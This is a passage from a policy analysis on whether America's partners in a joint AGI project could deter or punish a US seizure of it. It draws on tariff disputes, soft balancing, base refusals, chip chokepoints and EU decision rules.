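The United States retreated from a tariff threat in January 2026. On 17 January Trump announced a 10% tariff on goods from Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Germany, France, the Netherlands and Britain, which opposed his attempt to acquire Greenland. The tariff was to start on 1 February, rise to 25% in June and last until the United States had a deal to buy the island. Denmark had not agreed to sell when he dropped the tariffs on 21 January, saying that he and NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, had agreed on the framework of a deal.

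| Dispute | What Washington threatened | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2025 | Tariffs of up to 30% (briefly 50%) | Prepared tariffs but did not impose them | 15% tariff on most EU goods |
| Canada, 2025 | An end to trade talks and new tariffs | Repealed its digital services tax | Talks resumed, but tariffs still rose |
| Greenland, 2026 | Tariffs of 10%, then 25%, on eight countries | Refused to discuss a sale and prepared to retaliate | Tariffs dropped after four days |

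European retaliation is one possible explanation. The EU's suspension of its €93 billion tariff package was due to expire in early February, so the tariffs would start unless governments agreed to stop them. This is close to the automatic commitment that Schelling recommends. President Macron called for using the Anti-Coercion Instrument, and the European Parliament froze its approval of the 2025 trade deal. But Germany and Italy were less keen to escalate, the Commission did not start the Anti-Coercion procedure, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly mocked Europe's ability to respond.

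The timing fits the markets better. On 20 January, the first day of American trading after the announcement, the S&P 500 share index fell about 2%, the dollar weakened and yields on US government bonds rose. The rise in yields is weaker evidence than the fall in shares, because a sharp fall in Japanese government bonds that day was pushing up yields around the world. The next day, in his speech at Davos, Trump blamed the dispute for the fall in shares, though he said "Iceland" instead of "Greenland". He dropped the tariffs a few hours later.

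Most Americans also opposed the policy. In polls that month, fewer than one in five supported trying to acquire Greenland. Several Republican senators also criticised the threats to allies. This opposition helps explain why Trump said at Davos that he would not use force. It explains the timing less well, because the policy had been unpopular for a year and he had still threatened the tariffs. The Supreme Court was also considering whether he could lawfully impose such tariffs, and it ruled the following month that he could not.

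The market explanation probably deserves the most weight, but it depends partly on the prospect of European retaliation. Investors sold American shares because they feared a trade war, which would have required Europe to retaliate. If everyone had expected the EU to accept the tariffs as it had in 2025, shares might have fallen much less. Europe may therefore have helped change Trump's mind even if he did not fear its tariffs directly. It also helped that retreating was easy, since he had not yet imposed the tariffs and could present the framework as a success.

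Europe did not become much bolder afterwards. It extended the suspension of its tariffs and later gave final approval to a modified version of the trade deal, according to Law360's *EU Implements US Trade Deal, With Safeguards*. When the temporary tariffs that replaced the unlawful ones were about to lapse in July, Euronews' *EU set to bow to fresh US tariffs after current regime lapses* (2026) described Europe as ready to accept new ones. The governments that had refused to discuss Greenland were willing to make concessions on trade, which suggests that they judge each dispute by what is at stake. An American seizure of AGI would threaten their sovereignty more than the Greenland tariffs did, but it would also give Washington a far better reason to tolerate a week of stock market losses.

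## Withholding legitimacy, sites and staff

Legitimacy here means other people's belief that a project has the right to proceed. If the United States seized a joint AGI, many people in the partner countries would stop believing the project had that right, and so might many Americans. This loss of legitimacy could do the United States no practical harm, even if the seizure was plainly morally wrong.

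In the deterrence test, lost legitimacy adds to L only if somebody acts on it. An ally might refuse the use of a base, a town might refuse a data centre, an intelligence service might share less, a researcher might resign, or an undecided country might buy Chinese systems instead. Lost legitimacy could also make an embargo easier to enforce, because companies and voters in the partner countries would resist it less if they thought the United States had cheated them.

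### Soft balancing

The 2003 invasion of Iraq started a debate among political scientists about whether such costs restrain the United States. In *Soft Balancing against the United States*, Pape (2005) argued that other major powers had begun to use international institutions, economic policy and diplomacy to frustrate American plans without directly challenging American forces. This is called soft balancing, as opposed to hard balancing through alliances and arms build-ups.

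Paul (2005), in *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy*, gives three conditions under which states choose soft balancing. The dominant state worries them but does not yet seriously threaten their sovereignty. It provides security and economic benefits that they cannot simply replace. And it cannot easily retaliate, because their resistance is indirect.

Paul examines two cases. In 1999 Russia and China blocked UN Security Council approval for NATO to bomb Yugoslavia over Kosovo. NATO bombed anyway, and the Council voted 12 to 3 against their resolution to stop the bombing. Paul thinks Russia and China still influenced the settlement, which kept Kosovo formally within Yugoslavia. In 2003 France, Germany and Russia blocked UN approval for invading Iraq, and the United States invaded without it. The United States then found it harder to get peacekeepers. India, for example, turned down a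 request for about 17,000 troops because there was no UN mandate. In June 2004 the United States accepted a resolution that returned partial sovereignty to an Iraqi government.

In both cases the opponents failed to stop the action but gained some influence over what followed. This is mildly encouraging for partners who would settle for a share in the use of a seized AGI, but it gives little hope to those who want the seizure reversed.

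Brooks and Wohlforth (2005), in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, attribute these events to economic interests, regional security, disagreement over the policy itself, and domestic politics, rather than to fear of American power. Germany's chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, was losing an election campaign until he took an uncompromising stand against the war. The French government tried to avoid a public fight. It offered to voice disapproval and stand aside if Washington did not seek a second UN resolution, but Britain's prime minister, Tony Blair, needed one for domestic reasons.

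If Brooks and Wohlforth are right, such refusals make poor threats, because voters who object to any unpopular American policy raise not only q but also r, the chance that Washington is punished despite keeping the agreement. But domestic politics can also make punishment more credible. Schröder won his election, and a leader who gains votes by defying Washington may do so even if the country as a whole loses. American retaliation was also mild. Brooks and Wohlforth quote Condoleezza Rice as saying that the United States should "punish France, ignore Germany, and forgive Russia".

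The best example of a partner's refusal changing an American decision is probably Syria in 2013. President Obama was preparing air strikes after a chemical attack by the Syrian government. On 29 August the British parliament voted by 285 to 272 against taking part. Two days later Obama announced that he would ask Congress first, and he dropped the strikes after Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. American forces didn't need British help, so Obama mainly lost legitimacy. But he already had doubts about the strikes. President Bush, by contrast, was determined to invade Iraq, and about seven in ten Americans supported that war once it had begun. A loss of legitimacy might therefore stop a president who half believed that an AGI project was too dangerous, but would be unlikely to stop one who was sure the project should go ahead.

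These mild responses may not carry over to AGI. France and Germany met Paul's first condition in 2003 because they did not fear for their own independence. Paul expects states that do fear for it to turn to hard balancing, and an American seizure of AGI might frighten France and Germany enough to do so.

*Soft Balancing, Institutions, and Peaceful Change* argues that an institution can give weaker states legitimate cover for sanctions against a stronger one. In an AGI coalition, a formal finding that the United States had broken the treaty could provide that cover. In Forethought's plan, though, the United States could outvote all its partners, so they would need independent inspectors or a court to make the finding.

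### Turkey's refusal in 2003

The United States planned to invade Iraq from the north as well as the south by sending the 4th Infantry Division through Turkey. On 1 March 2003 more members of the Turkish parliament voted for the plan than against it, but 19 abstentions left it three votes short of the majority it needed. Brooks and Wohlforth point out that the governing party's leaders supported the plan, and that the army and the opposition had expected it to pass, so Turkey's refusal was largely an accident. Turkey lost an American offer of about $6 billion in grants, which could have supported much larger loans.

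The division had about 17,500 soldiers, and about 40 ships had to carry its equipment through the Suez Canal to Kuwait instead, according to NNBW's *Pentagon abandons Turkey option for routing heavy armored force into northern Iraq*. Turkey still opened its airspace, and about 1,000 American paratroopers landed in the north. Baghdad fell on 9 April, before the division joined the main fighting. Brooks and Wohlforth conclude that Turkey's refusal did not make the invasion less effective, though nobody could be sure of this beforehand.

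Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld disagreed, saying in 2005 that with the division in the north, American forces would have killed or captured more of Saddam Hussein's supporters and the insurgency would have been weaker, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Defense Chief Reflects on Invasion Regrets*. Rumsfeld had an obvious reason to blame Turkey for a war that was going badly. The Washington Times (2006) reported that Lieutenant Colonel John Agoglia, a senior war planner who had helped negotiate with the Turks, reached a different conclusion. The American commander, General Tommy Franks, even claimed that the ships waiting off Turkey had helped by keeping Iraqi divisions in the north.

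Turkey also lost influence. USIP, a research institute funded by Congress, found that after refusing, Turkey had little say over Iraq's future, including that of the Iraqi Kurds, its main concern. A weaker member that quit a joint AGI project might similarly lose its say in how the United States used the result.

### European bases and the war with Iran

European governments had much more to withhold when the United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026. The campaign relied on about 40 bases and 80,000 personnel in Europe, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis summarised in Hvylya's *Trump calls Europe cowards but Iran war shows how badly the U.S. needs its bases there*. B-1 bombers loaded weapons in England, and crews in Germany directed attack drones. ItaMilRadar's *European bases enabled the US air campaign against Iran* (2026) concludes that the campaign would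 probably have been impossible on that scale without Europe.

Spain refused from the start to let the United States use its bases at Rota and Morón. ARY News' *Spain refuses to let US use bases for Iran attacks* (2026) reported that fifteen American aircraft left the bases and at least seven of them flew to Ramstein in Germany. Britain also refused at first but soon allowed its bases to be used for what it called collective self-defence. On 3 March Trump threatened to end all trade with Spain, according to Hussein and Naishadham's *Trump threatens Spain with trade war after it refuses to roll over* (2026). The next day the White House said Spain had agreed to cooperate. Spain's defence minister, Margarita Robles, denied this, according to OPB's *A rift between Spain and Trump widens over Spanish opposition* (2026).

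The refusals spread during March. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez told parliament that Spain had rejected every flight plan connected with the war, including those for refuelling aircraft, according to The Aviationist (2026). Italy turned away aircraft bound for the Middle East from its base at Sigonella because Washington had not asked in advance, according to Fox News' *More key US allies block military flights as Iran war rift widens*. France refused to let a plane carrying ammunition to Israel cross its airspace, according to Axios' *Trump attacks allies, signals Iran war may end without opening Hormuz* (2026).

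Legitimacy was at least part of Spain's motive. Robles called the war "profoundly illegal and profoundly unjust" (PBS, *Spain closes airspace to U.S. planes involved in Iran war*). But the military effect was small. Bombers had to change their routes and logistics, according to Channels TV's *Spain Shuts Airspace For US Planes Involved In Iran War* (2026), and the campaign went on. The constant-elasticity formula may explain why. If Rota and Morón were two of 40 equally useful bases and s were 3, losing them would raise the cost of basing by less than 3%, while losing 36 of the 40 would more than triple it. Britain and Germany could have done far more damage than Spain, but they kept their bases open.

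Trump is not known to have carried out his trade threat, and doing so would have been difficult because Spain belongs to the EU's single market. In June Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Spain's refusal had made Washington reconsider staying in NATO, according to Ara's *Rubio says Spain's refusal of the use of the Morón and Rota* (2026). Yet by August the United States was expanding Morón to take more B-52 bombers, according to Altman and Trevithick's *U.S. Expanding B-52 Bomber Capacity At Moron Air Base In Spain* (2026). Either Washington did not expect another refusal or the location was too useful to give up.

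These cases show that allies will sometimes refuse the United States despite a direct threat. However, a base gives them leverage mainly when Washington wants to fight a war nearby, and a secret AGI project in Texas wouldn't need the base at Rota. Governments also often criticize the United States without withholding help. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that France and Germany let American aircraft cross their airspace in 2003, even though they led the opposition to the Iraq war.

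### Intelligence and undecided countries

Partners could quickly reduce the intelligence they share, without announcing it. In November 2025 Britain reportedly stopped passing on some information about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it thought American strikes on them were illegal. The strikes continued. Some intelligence sites would be much harder for the United States to replace. Pine Gap in central Australia controls American spy satellites and receives early warning of missile launches, and building a substitute would probably take years. But Australia relies on the same warnings, so shutting the Americans out would also weaken its own defence.

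*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) finds that South Korea, Singapore and India usually delay commitments, align with the United States or China on selected issues, and try to mediate between competing rules. If countries outside the coalition responded to a breach in the same way, many might use both American and Chinese AI rather than side with China. This would cost American companies some sales but would not create a united opposition.

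Tran also argues that trust in advanced AI systems depends increasingly on audits and certificates, because outsiders can't fully understand the systems. Partners with respected testing institutes could refuse to certify a system that the United States had seized. This might slow its sale to foreign banks and hospitals, but it would not affect the American army or an American laboratory using the system.

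### What a joint project would give the partners

A joint project would give its members new things to withhold. The table shows what a government could lawfully do with each.

| Asset | What the partner's government could do | How easily the United States could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres on its soil | Cut the power or take control under emergency laws, often with compensation | Easily, unless chip supplies have also stopped |
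| Officials and scientists on loan | Recall them at once | Within months for most |
| Citizens working for American companies | Very little without a new law | Fairly easily, with visas and high pay |
| Local research offices of American companies | Restrict transfers of new technology | Partly, because existing code is already in America |
| Its share of a decryption key | Refuse to supply it | By copying a running model or training a new one |

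Switching off a data centre removes computing power immediately, unlike a chip embargo, but the partners host little of the total. About 18% of AI compute is outside the United States and China, which comes to about 9.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. It is uncertain how much of this American companies own. If they owned half, and half of that was in the eight weaker founder countries of Forethought's plan, those countries could switch off about 2.4 million H100-equivalents, equal to 6% of the stock in the United States. At the recent rate of sales, the United States would receive that much new compute in less than four weeks. It could not replace the lost compute if other partners had stopped the supply of chips, so the two punishments would work much better together.

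Individual sites are small. In October 2025 the British cloud company Nscale agreed to provide Microsoft with about 200,000 Nvidia chips, roughly 88,000 of them in Britain, Norway and Portugal. Those 88,000 are equivalent to about 200,000 H100s, or 0.5% of the American stock. The deal also shows that an American company may control chips in a building it doesn't own. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that developers and outside investors partly own some of the compute it attributes to technology companies. A government could probably give orders to a local owner more easily than to Microsoft.

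Under Forethought's even split, if the United States defected and lost the partners' half of the joint project's compute, it could replace that half with chips at home. For a project using 4 million H100-equivalents, this would take about 5% of its domestic chips. Copying a saved model to another data centre might take only hours, though preparing a large enough cluster could take weeks. The partners would also hurt themselves if they shut down ordinary cloud sites, because local hospitals and banks use many of them.

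On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to give itself a veto over decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. It feared that Nexperia's owner would move technology and production to China. Within days China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, which package most of its chips, and European carmakers began to run short. The Dutch suspended the order on 19 November. An American cloud company that lost a data centre to a host government could retaliate even faster, by suspending service to customers in that country.

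### Researchers

American AI laboratories depend heavily on foreign staff, but many of them do not come from the partner countries. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute, studied researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top researchers working at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. The remaining quarter had taken theirs in other countries, including India. A leaked list of 44 people on Meta's superintelligence team in 2025 reportedly showed that half came from China. Most of the researchers would therefore stay even if all citizens of partner countries went home.

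Democratic governments also have little power to call private citizens home. They could pass a law like the American rule of October 2022, which requires US citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before helping to make advanced chips in China. Within days of that rule, many American engineers stopped work at Chinese chip companies. A British or Dutch law would be weaker, because researchers settled in California could ignore it if they did not plan to return, and the US government could offer them citizenship.

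Britain might also use the National Security and Investment Act to keep Google DeepMind's new research in London, where the company has its headquarters and many of its researchers. The act lets the government block some transfers of technology, and in 2022 the government used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing a vision sensor to a Chinese company. But Google could continue with the code it already had in California and would probably offer to move the staff there.

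Researchers may have more influence when they act for themselves. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within five days. But Microsoft had offered the employees jobs and enough computing power to continue their work, which few partner governments could match. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire, but the Pentagon continued the project with other companies.

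### Shared control of the weights

Refusing to supply part of a decryption key may be the most credible punishment available, because it requires no embargo and the partners lose little except their own access to the model. Under Forethought's plan, any four founders could make the stored model useless by refusing.

The United States could get around this by copying the weights while the model was running, or by training another model. Retraining a model that took 10^28 operations, ten times Forethought's limit for outside projects, would take about 72 days on 4 million H100s at the speed used in the earlier estimate. The American staff would already know how to do it. The partners' key shares might delay the United States by two or three months, provided nobody had already copied the weights.

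Britain once had a similar veto. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, it joined the American project to build an atomic bomb, and each country promised not to use the weapon without the other's consent. Britain sent about two dozen scientists to the laboratory at Los Alamos. In 1946 Congress banned sharing nuclear information with other countries. Most of its members did not know about the secret agreement. In 1948, Britain badly needed American economic aid. It gave up its veto and let the United States have two years' supply of uranium from the Belgian Congo in return for limited technical cooperation.

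The scientists were more useful to Britain than the veto. They brought home knowledge that helped it test its own bomb in 1952, and the United States resumed full cooperation in 1958, after Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb. This suggests that partners in an AGI project should place their researchers on the teams that train the models as well as the boards that oversee them. But Britain needed six years after the American ban to test a bomb, and researchers returning from an AGI project would also need millions of chips.

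## Whether the weaker members would act together

Britain was bargaining alone with the United States when it gave up its veto over the atomic bomb in 1948. The weaker members of an AGI coalition could try to resist together, which would spread the harm and make it harder for Washington to retaliate against everyone. But a successful punishment would benefit them all, while the lost sales and most of the retaliation would fall on whichever country controlled the chokepoint. This creates a collective action problem, because each member would rather that another carried out the punishment.

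### A punishment that pays for the group but not for the punisher

The credibility test, which compares the benefit of punishing with its cost, can have different results for a group and for the member that has to act. Suppose a coalition has three weaker members, and a successful punishment is worth 20 to each of them. Only one, the supplier, has a chokepoint. If it used the chokepoint, it would lose 15 in trade and 20 from American retaliation.

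| Member | Benefit | Cost | Net result without compensation | Net result if the others pay 10 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | 20 | 35 | −15 | +5 |
| Second member | 20 | 0 | +20 | +10 |
| Third member | 20 | 0 | +20 | +10 |
| Whole group | 60 | 35 | +25 | +25 |

Punishing the breach would gain the group 60 at a cost of 35, but the supplier would bear the whole cost and gain only 20, so it would not act. The other two could persuade it to act by paying it more than 15 between them. If they paid 10 each, all three would be better off than if nobody had acted.

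Compensation also makes the threat harder to defeat. Without it, Washington could stop the supplier with any counter-punishment above 5. If the other members were willing to pay the supplier as much as the punishment was worth to them, the counter-punishment would have to exceed 45.

The United States could also outbid the other members. An American offer worth 6 would outweigh the supplier's net gain of 5. The other members could raise their payments to 20 each, at which point they would have nothing left to gain, but the supplier would still accept an American offer worth more than 25. A government that expected to gain 100 from defecting could make that offer and still come out ahead.

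Payments are harder to organise in a larger group. If the same benefit of 60 were spread over eight members, the number of weaker founders in Forethought's plan, each would gain 7.5. The supplier would be 27.5 short, and at least four of the other seven would have to contribute to make up the difference. If only four did, each would give up almost its whole gain, so each of the seven would prefer to leave the payment to the others.

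The supplier would also have to trust the promise, because once Washington had given way to the embargo, the others would already have what they wanted and might not pay. They could solve this by paying into a joint fund when they signed the treaty, with rules that released the money as soon as a member suspended exports after a formal finding of a breach.

The sums would be affordable. The earlier estimates for the Netherlands, €14 billion a year in lost ASML sales and €6 billion from losing American AI models, add up to about 1.7% of Dutch GDP but less than 0.1% of the combined GDP of the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and Australia.

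Governments have compensated one another for this kind of sacrifice before. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, Turkey joined the UN embargo and shut the pipeline that carried Iraqi oil across its territory. Donors pledged more than $10 billion to Turkey, Egypt and Jordan, the countries the crisis had hurt most, though Turkey later complained that its losses had been much larger than the aid. The United States organised those donors, and partners punishing the United States would have to arrange compensation without its help. They also could not compensate Taiwan for losing American protection, because none of them could defend it against China.

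### When any one chokepoint would be enough

Several members of an AGI coalition would control chokepoints, and a long interruption to any one of them would stop most production of AI chips. Withholding both photoresist and memory would therefore add little to the effect of withholding either one. The main advantage of combining chokepoints is that if Washington won over one supplier, another could still act.

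This insurance could make punishment much more likely. Suppose each of four suppliers has an independent 30% chance of acting. If any one of them is enough, the chance of punishment is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. If all four must act, it is 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. Suppliers of the same input are closer to the second case, because buyers can turn to whoever keeps selling, and by the supplier-share formula the last supplier to stop selling does the most damage.

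In practice the four decisions would not be independent, because each supplier would know that the others could act instead. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose a successful punishment is worth 20 to each supplier and costs 10 to whichever one carries it out. A lone supplier would certainly act. With several, acting brings a sure 10, while waiting brings 20 if another supplier acts and nothing otherwise. If they have not agreed who should go first, each is undecided only when the chance that nobody else will act is exactly one-half. With n suppliers, the chance that nobody acts at all is then

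(1/2)^(n/(n − 1))

The chance of punishment falls from 75% with two suppliers to 65% with three and 60% with four. Deterrence in the earlier illustration required a chance of more than two-thirds, so two suppliers would deter the United States but three would not, even though each would be willing to punish if it were the only supplier. If two suppliers both acted, each would also bear the full cost, when one would have been enough. The members could avoid both problems by specifying in the treaty who acts first and compensating that member, though Washington would then know which member to pressure.

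### Pooling chokepoints in exchange for frontier models

In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj proposes that middle powers pool their chokepoints and use them to bargain for access to frontier American models. The post presents this as a cheaper first step than the $500 billion allied AI project that Leicht described. If the pool broke up, its members would have spent little. If it lasted a while, they could later use the same alliance to build their own model.

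Judith Dada outlined the coalition in an Economist article after the June 2026 directive. As guywj summarises it, the Netherlands would bring ASML, South Korea its high-bandwidth memory, Japan its chipmaking equipment, Canada and Norway energy, Germany industrial data, and Britain talent and security expertise. Each contribution is fragile alone, but together they might help the group withstand American escalation.

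Governments could withhold some of these more easily than others. Data from German factories belongs to companies, and the leading laboratories have built their models without most of it. Norway sells its gas mainly to Europe. Canada does supply the United States with oil and electricity, and in March 2025 the province of Ontario answered American tariffs with a 25% surcharge on the electricity it sold to Michigan, Minnesota and New York. The next day Trump threatened to double the tariff on Canadian steel and aluminium to 50%, and Ontario suspended the surcharge within hours. No other country shared the cost with Ontario, because none had a reason to.

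guywj admits that the United States might defeat the pool by "picking off allies one by one", and answers that Leicht's project could fail in the same way at a much higher price. That is a good argument for trying the pool first, but it does not make the pool more likely to hold. Access to models is an especially easy prize to divide, because Washington can grant it to one country and refuse it to the next. If the United States repaired a breach by readmitting inspectors, by contrast, every member would benefit at once.

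Allies have usually made separate deals when Washington offered them. Britain agreed to a 10% American tariff in May 2025, and Japan, the EU and South Korea each accepted 15% within about a week of one another in late July. Those three faced the same threat but didn't bargain together, and Japan and South Korea also promised hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. After the June 2026 directive, Britain asked for an exemption for itself. A pool could require its members to refuse access unless Washington offered it to all of them, but a member with a good offer would be tempted to break that rule.

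Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) supports cooperation among middle powers but argues that they should not treat their place in the supply chain as leverage, because this would invite a confrontation. It says even a cautious joint effort might lead Washington to put conditions on AI chip exports, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, threaten semiconductor tariffs or use its security ties to discourage members from taking part. It recommends that they prepare by stockpiling chips, using software that can move between cloud providers, and promising to buy from each other.

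Their caution fits Schelling's point about assurance, because a pool that threatened embargoes to get better terms for AI models would give Washington less reason to keep an AGI agreement. But Dylan's interviews with former American officials suggest that a threat nobody mentions may not deter at all. The partners could address both problems by stating publicly that they would use the pool only in response to a defined breach of the AGI treaty.

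### Collective resilience

In *Collective Resilience* (2023), the political scientist Victor Cha developed a similar idea for countries under economic pressure from China. They would promise that if China used trade to coerce any one of them, all would restrict exports that China depends on heavily. Cha modeled this on Article 5 of the NATO treaty, which treats an attack on one member as an attack on all.

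Cha bases the argument on trade data. In testimony to a US House committee, *Examining China's Coercive Economic Tactics*, Cha reported that 18 countries China had targeted sold it more than $46 billion a year of goods for which they supplied over 70% of its imports. That included more than $12 billion of goods for which they supplied over 90%. Japan, for example, supplied over 90% of China's imported silver powder, which is used in solar panels, and most of the rest came from the United States and South Korea.

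These figures measure China's dependence on imports, but Cha acknowledges that China could make some of the goods itself at a significant cost. The list also includes goods China could do without, such as whisky, brandy and grass seed for football pitches. The G7 countries and Australia sold China about $37 billion of goods in the 70% category in 2022, or about 1.4% of its imports. That figure may understate the possible harm, since the loss of a cheap ingredient can shut down an expensive factory, but most of the goods on the list are not critical inputs like photoresist.

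Cha expects free-riding, and expects small states to fear that China would single them out as the weakest members. Companies might also refuse to take part. Cha therefore suggests starting with the G7 and Australia, which are too large for China to coerce easily one by one. Drezner's work on sanctions between allies supports the view that threats are hardest to make against friends. In a reply to Cha, he questions whether the plan is needed, noting that most countries China has targeted have made at most symbolic concessions and have not changed their alignment in any major way.

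A plan against the United States would have some advantages over Cha's. American AI companies depend on a few partners for machines, memory and chemicals that would take years to replace. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* counts more than 50 points in the chip supply chain at which one region controls over 65% of the world market. The United States holds some of these points, but its partners hold enough to do far more damage than an embargo on goods such as whisky and grass seed would.

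The members of Cha's group may be less willing to act against the United States than against China. The United States is the largest member and would probably organise the group, so a plan aimed at Washington would lose its leader. Most members also rely on American troops, intelligence or weapons, while none relies on China for its defence. Chinese trade restrictions are usually easy to see, at least for the exporters they hit, whereas the partners might argue for months over whether a secret American AI project existed.

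Work on collective resilience has so far focused mostly on China. JIIA (2026), a Japanese foreign policy institute, quotes Cha's definition of it as a response to "economic bullying by the Chinese government". IEP Bocconi's *Why Europe Risks Losing its Strategic Moment* cites a study that found the EU and Japan could gain significant bargaining power against China by pooling their strengths. Georgetown University's *China's Weaponization of Trade* announces a 2026 book by Cha and colleagues with data on more than 600 cases of Chinese pressure, but it also describes the United States as using trade to coerce other countries.

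### Who decides in the European Union

The Netherlands and Germany already make trade policy together through the EU, which should make joint action easier. But the relevant powers are split between Brussels and the national governments. Bruegel explains that an EU regulation harmonises controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, while each government decides on its own companies' licences. An embargo on American customers could therefore take three routes, and Washington would have to win over different governments to block each one.

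| Route | Who decides | Whom Washington would have to win over |
|---|---|---|
| National export licences | The Dutch government, for ASML | The Dutch government |
| EU sanctions, like those on Russia | All 27 governments | Any one government |
| Anti-Coercion Instrument | A qualified majority of governments | At least four governments with over 35% of the EU's population, or any 13 |

Sanctions would be the easiest to block, because a single government friendly to Washington could veto them. They also normally expire after six months or a year unless all 27 governments renew them, so Washington would have another chance to block them. The Anti-Coercion Instrument would be the hardest to block, though a breach of an AGI agreement might not meet its definition of coercion. The Dutch could also be outvoted and end up paying for a decision they had opposed, so other members would probably have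 to offer them compensation.

Germany has a chokepoint in Zeiss's mirrors, but EU law makes it difficult for Germany to use it alone. Dual-use goods (civilian products with possible military uses) can normally move between member states without a licence, so Germany would need an exceptional measure to stop Zeiss supplying ASML. Germany would be more useful supporting a Dutch embargo, by sharing the cost and refusing to let Zeiss sell mirrors to an American competitor of ASML.

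According to Bruegel, moving export controls to the EU level would spread countermeasures across the Union and make any single member less vulnerable to outside pressure. However, national intelligence services hold much of the information that licensing requires, and Brussels is further from the companies. Bruegel suggests copying the EU's system for screening foreign investment, in which governments share information and the Commission gives opinions, but each country makes the final decision. This would help the Dutch explain a restriction to their neighbours, but the US would still only have to persuade the Dutch government.

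Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed Dutch opposition to the MATCH Act at a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November 2026, according to a Politico report relayed by Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Several ministers raised the bill with the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma, said he felt supported by large EU countries and the European Commission, according to Nieuws.nl's *Sjoerdsma voelt steun vanuit Brussel voor verzet Match Act* (2026).

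The six countries have about 45% of the EU's population, so they would need at least nine more governments and another 20% of the population for a qualified majority. Germany has its own reason to help, because the bill threatens sales by Zeiss and Trumpf. France's trade minister said only that his government was worried and would wait to see what Congress decided.

The Dutch have mentioned retaliation only vaguely. If the bill becomes law, the government plans to ask Washington not to enforce it and to consider countermeasures with the EU, according to a Reuters report relayed by Ma (2026) in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*. The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act* (2026) also describes Brussels as preparing for a possible trade confrontation. In early December, Prime Minister Jetten told a technology summit in Paris that the bill would "also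 harm the American economy", according to *EU concerned over US legislation impacting chip industry* (The Munich Eye). Neither Jetten nor the Commission has publicly named a product that Europe would withhold.

EU solidarity weakened in 2025 when governments had to choose which American products to retaliate against. Member states sent the Commission many requests to remove items from its list, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Parapolitika. France, for example, wanted to spare American spirits because it feared tariffs on champagne and wine. Each request made sense for the country making it, but together they reduced the threat. On 14 July, two days after Trump announced a 30% tariff, ministers called the tariff unacceptable and broadly supported keeping the EU's first €21 billion of countermeasures suspended, according to the Council of the EU's *Foreign Affairs Council (Trade),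 14 July 2025* (2025).

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 divided the EU more directly, because it exempted ten member states from its limits on chip imports. The exemption left the Netherlands and Germany, the two countries best able to retaliate, with the least reason to do so. ECFR's *Why the EU needs an AI foreign policy* describes the EU's reaction as muted.

### Pax Silica and the Semicon Coalition

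Pax Silica, an international group, brings together most of the chip suppliers, but the US State Department runs it. By September 2026 it had 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU, according to Brookings. Taiwan takes part without having signed, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*. The group is meant to reduce dependence on China for everything from minerals to data centres, and its members get help buying American AI products.

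The Netherlands attended the pact's launch in December 2025 but signed only on 23 June 2026, the same day as the European Commission. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that it waited so that it could join with its European partners. Sjoerdsma signed during a trip to Washington whose main purpose was to lobby against the MATCH Act, and his government hoped that looking like a reliable partner would help persuade Congress. A supplier seeking Washington's favour in this way has a reason not to discuss embargoes with its neighbours.

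Pax Silica could still help the weaker members, because its meetings put Dutch, Japanese and Korean officials in regular contact and its work on supply chains could show them where the United States is most vulnerable. But they could not use it to organise a punishment. The Commission has confirmed that the declaration is not legally binding, according to a Euronews report cited in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026). Washington also convenes the meetings and could exclude a member that proposed retaliation.

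Washington may also discourage its partners from forming a similar group without it. Brookings discusses a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, in which the department would tell partners they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but the draft did not name China, so its wording could also cover a group of allied chip suppliers. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

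The Elcano Royal Institute argues that Washington prefers to deal with European countries separately, starting with the Netherlands, because it finds a divided Europe easier to manage. Even the January 2023 export-control deal, which covered Dutch and Japanese chipmaking equipment, came about because American officials brought the two governments together.

The Netherlands and eight other EU countries started the Semicon Coalition, which has no American member, in March 2025 to press for a stronger European chip policy. All 27 EU countries had joined by that September. The coalition could help governments identify Europe's chokepoints, decide where to spend subsidies and perhaps agree in advance how to compensate the Dutch. But it issues no export licences and has no fund of its own. It also leaves out Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which control the inputs that would have the quickest effect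 if withheld.

### Possible groups

A new group could be small. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, argues for small coalitions of countries with complementary strengths, which would spread leverage widely enough to discourage coercion by a superpower. A small group would also have fewer members tempted to leave the burden to others. But an embargo organised by the Netherlands, Germany and Japan would have to cover factories in Taiwan and South Korea, whose governments might side with Washington to keep those factories open.

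If the three supplied those factories only on condition that the factories refused American AI customers, Taiwan could truthfully tell Washington that it had no choice. This might protect it from some American retaliation.

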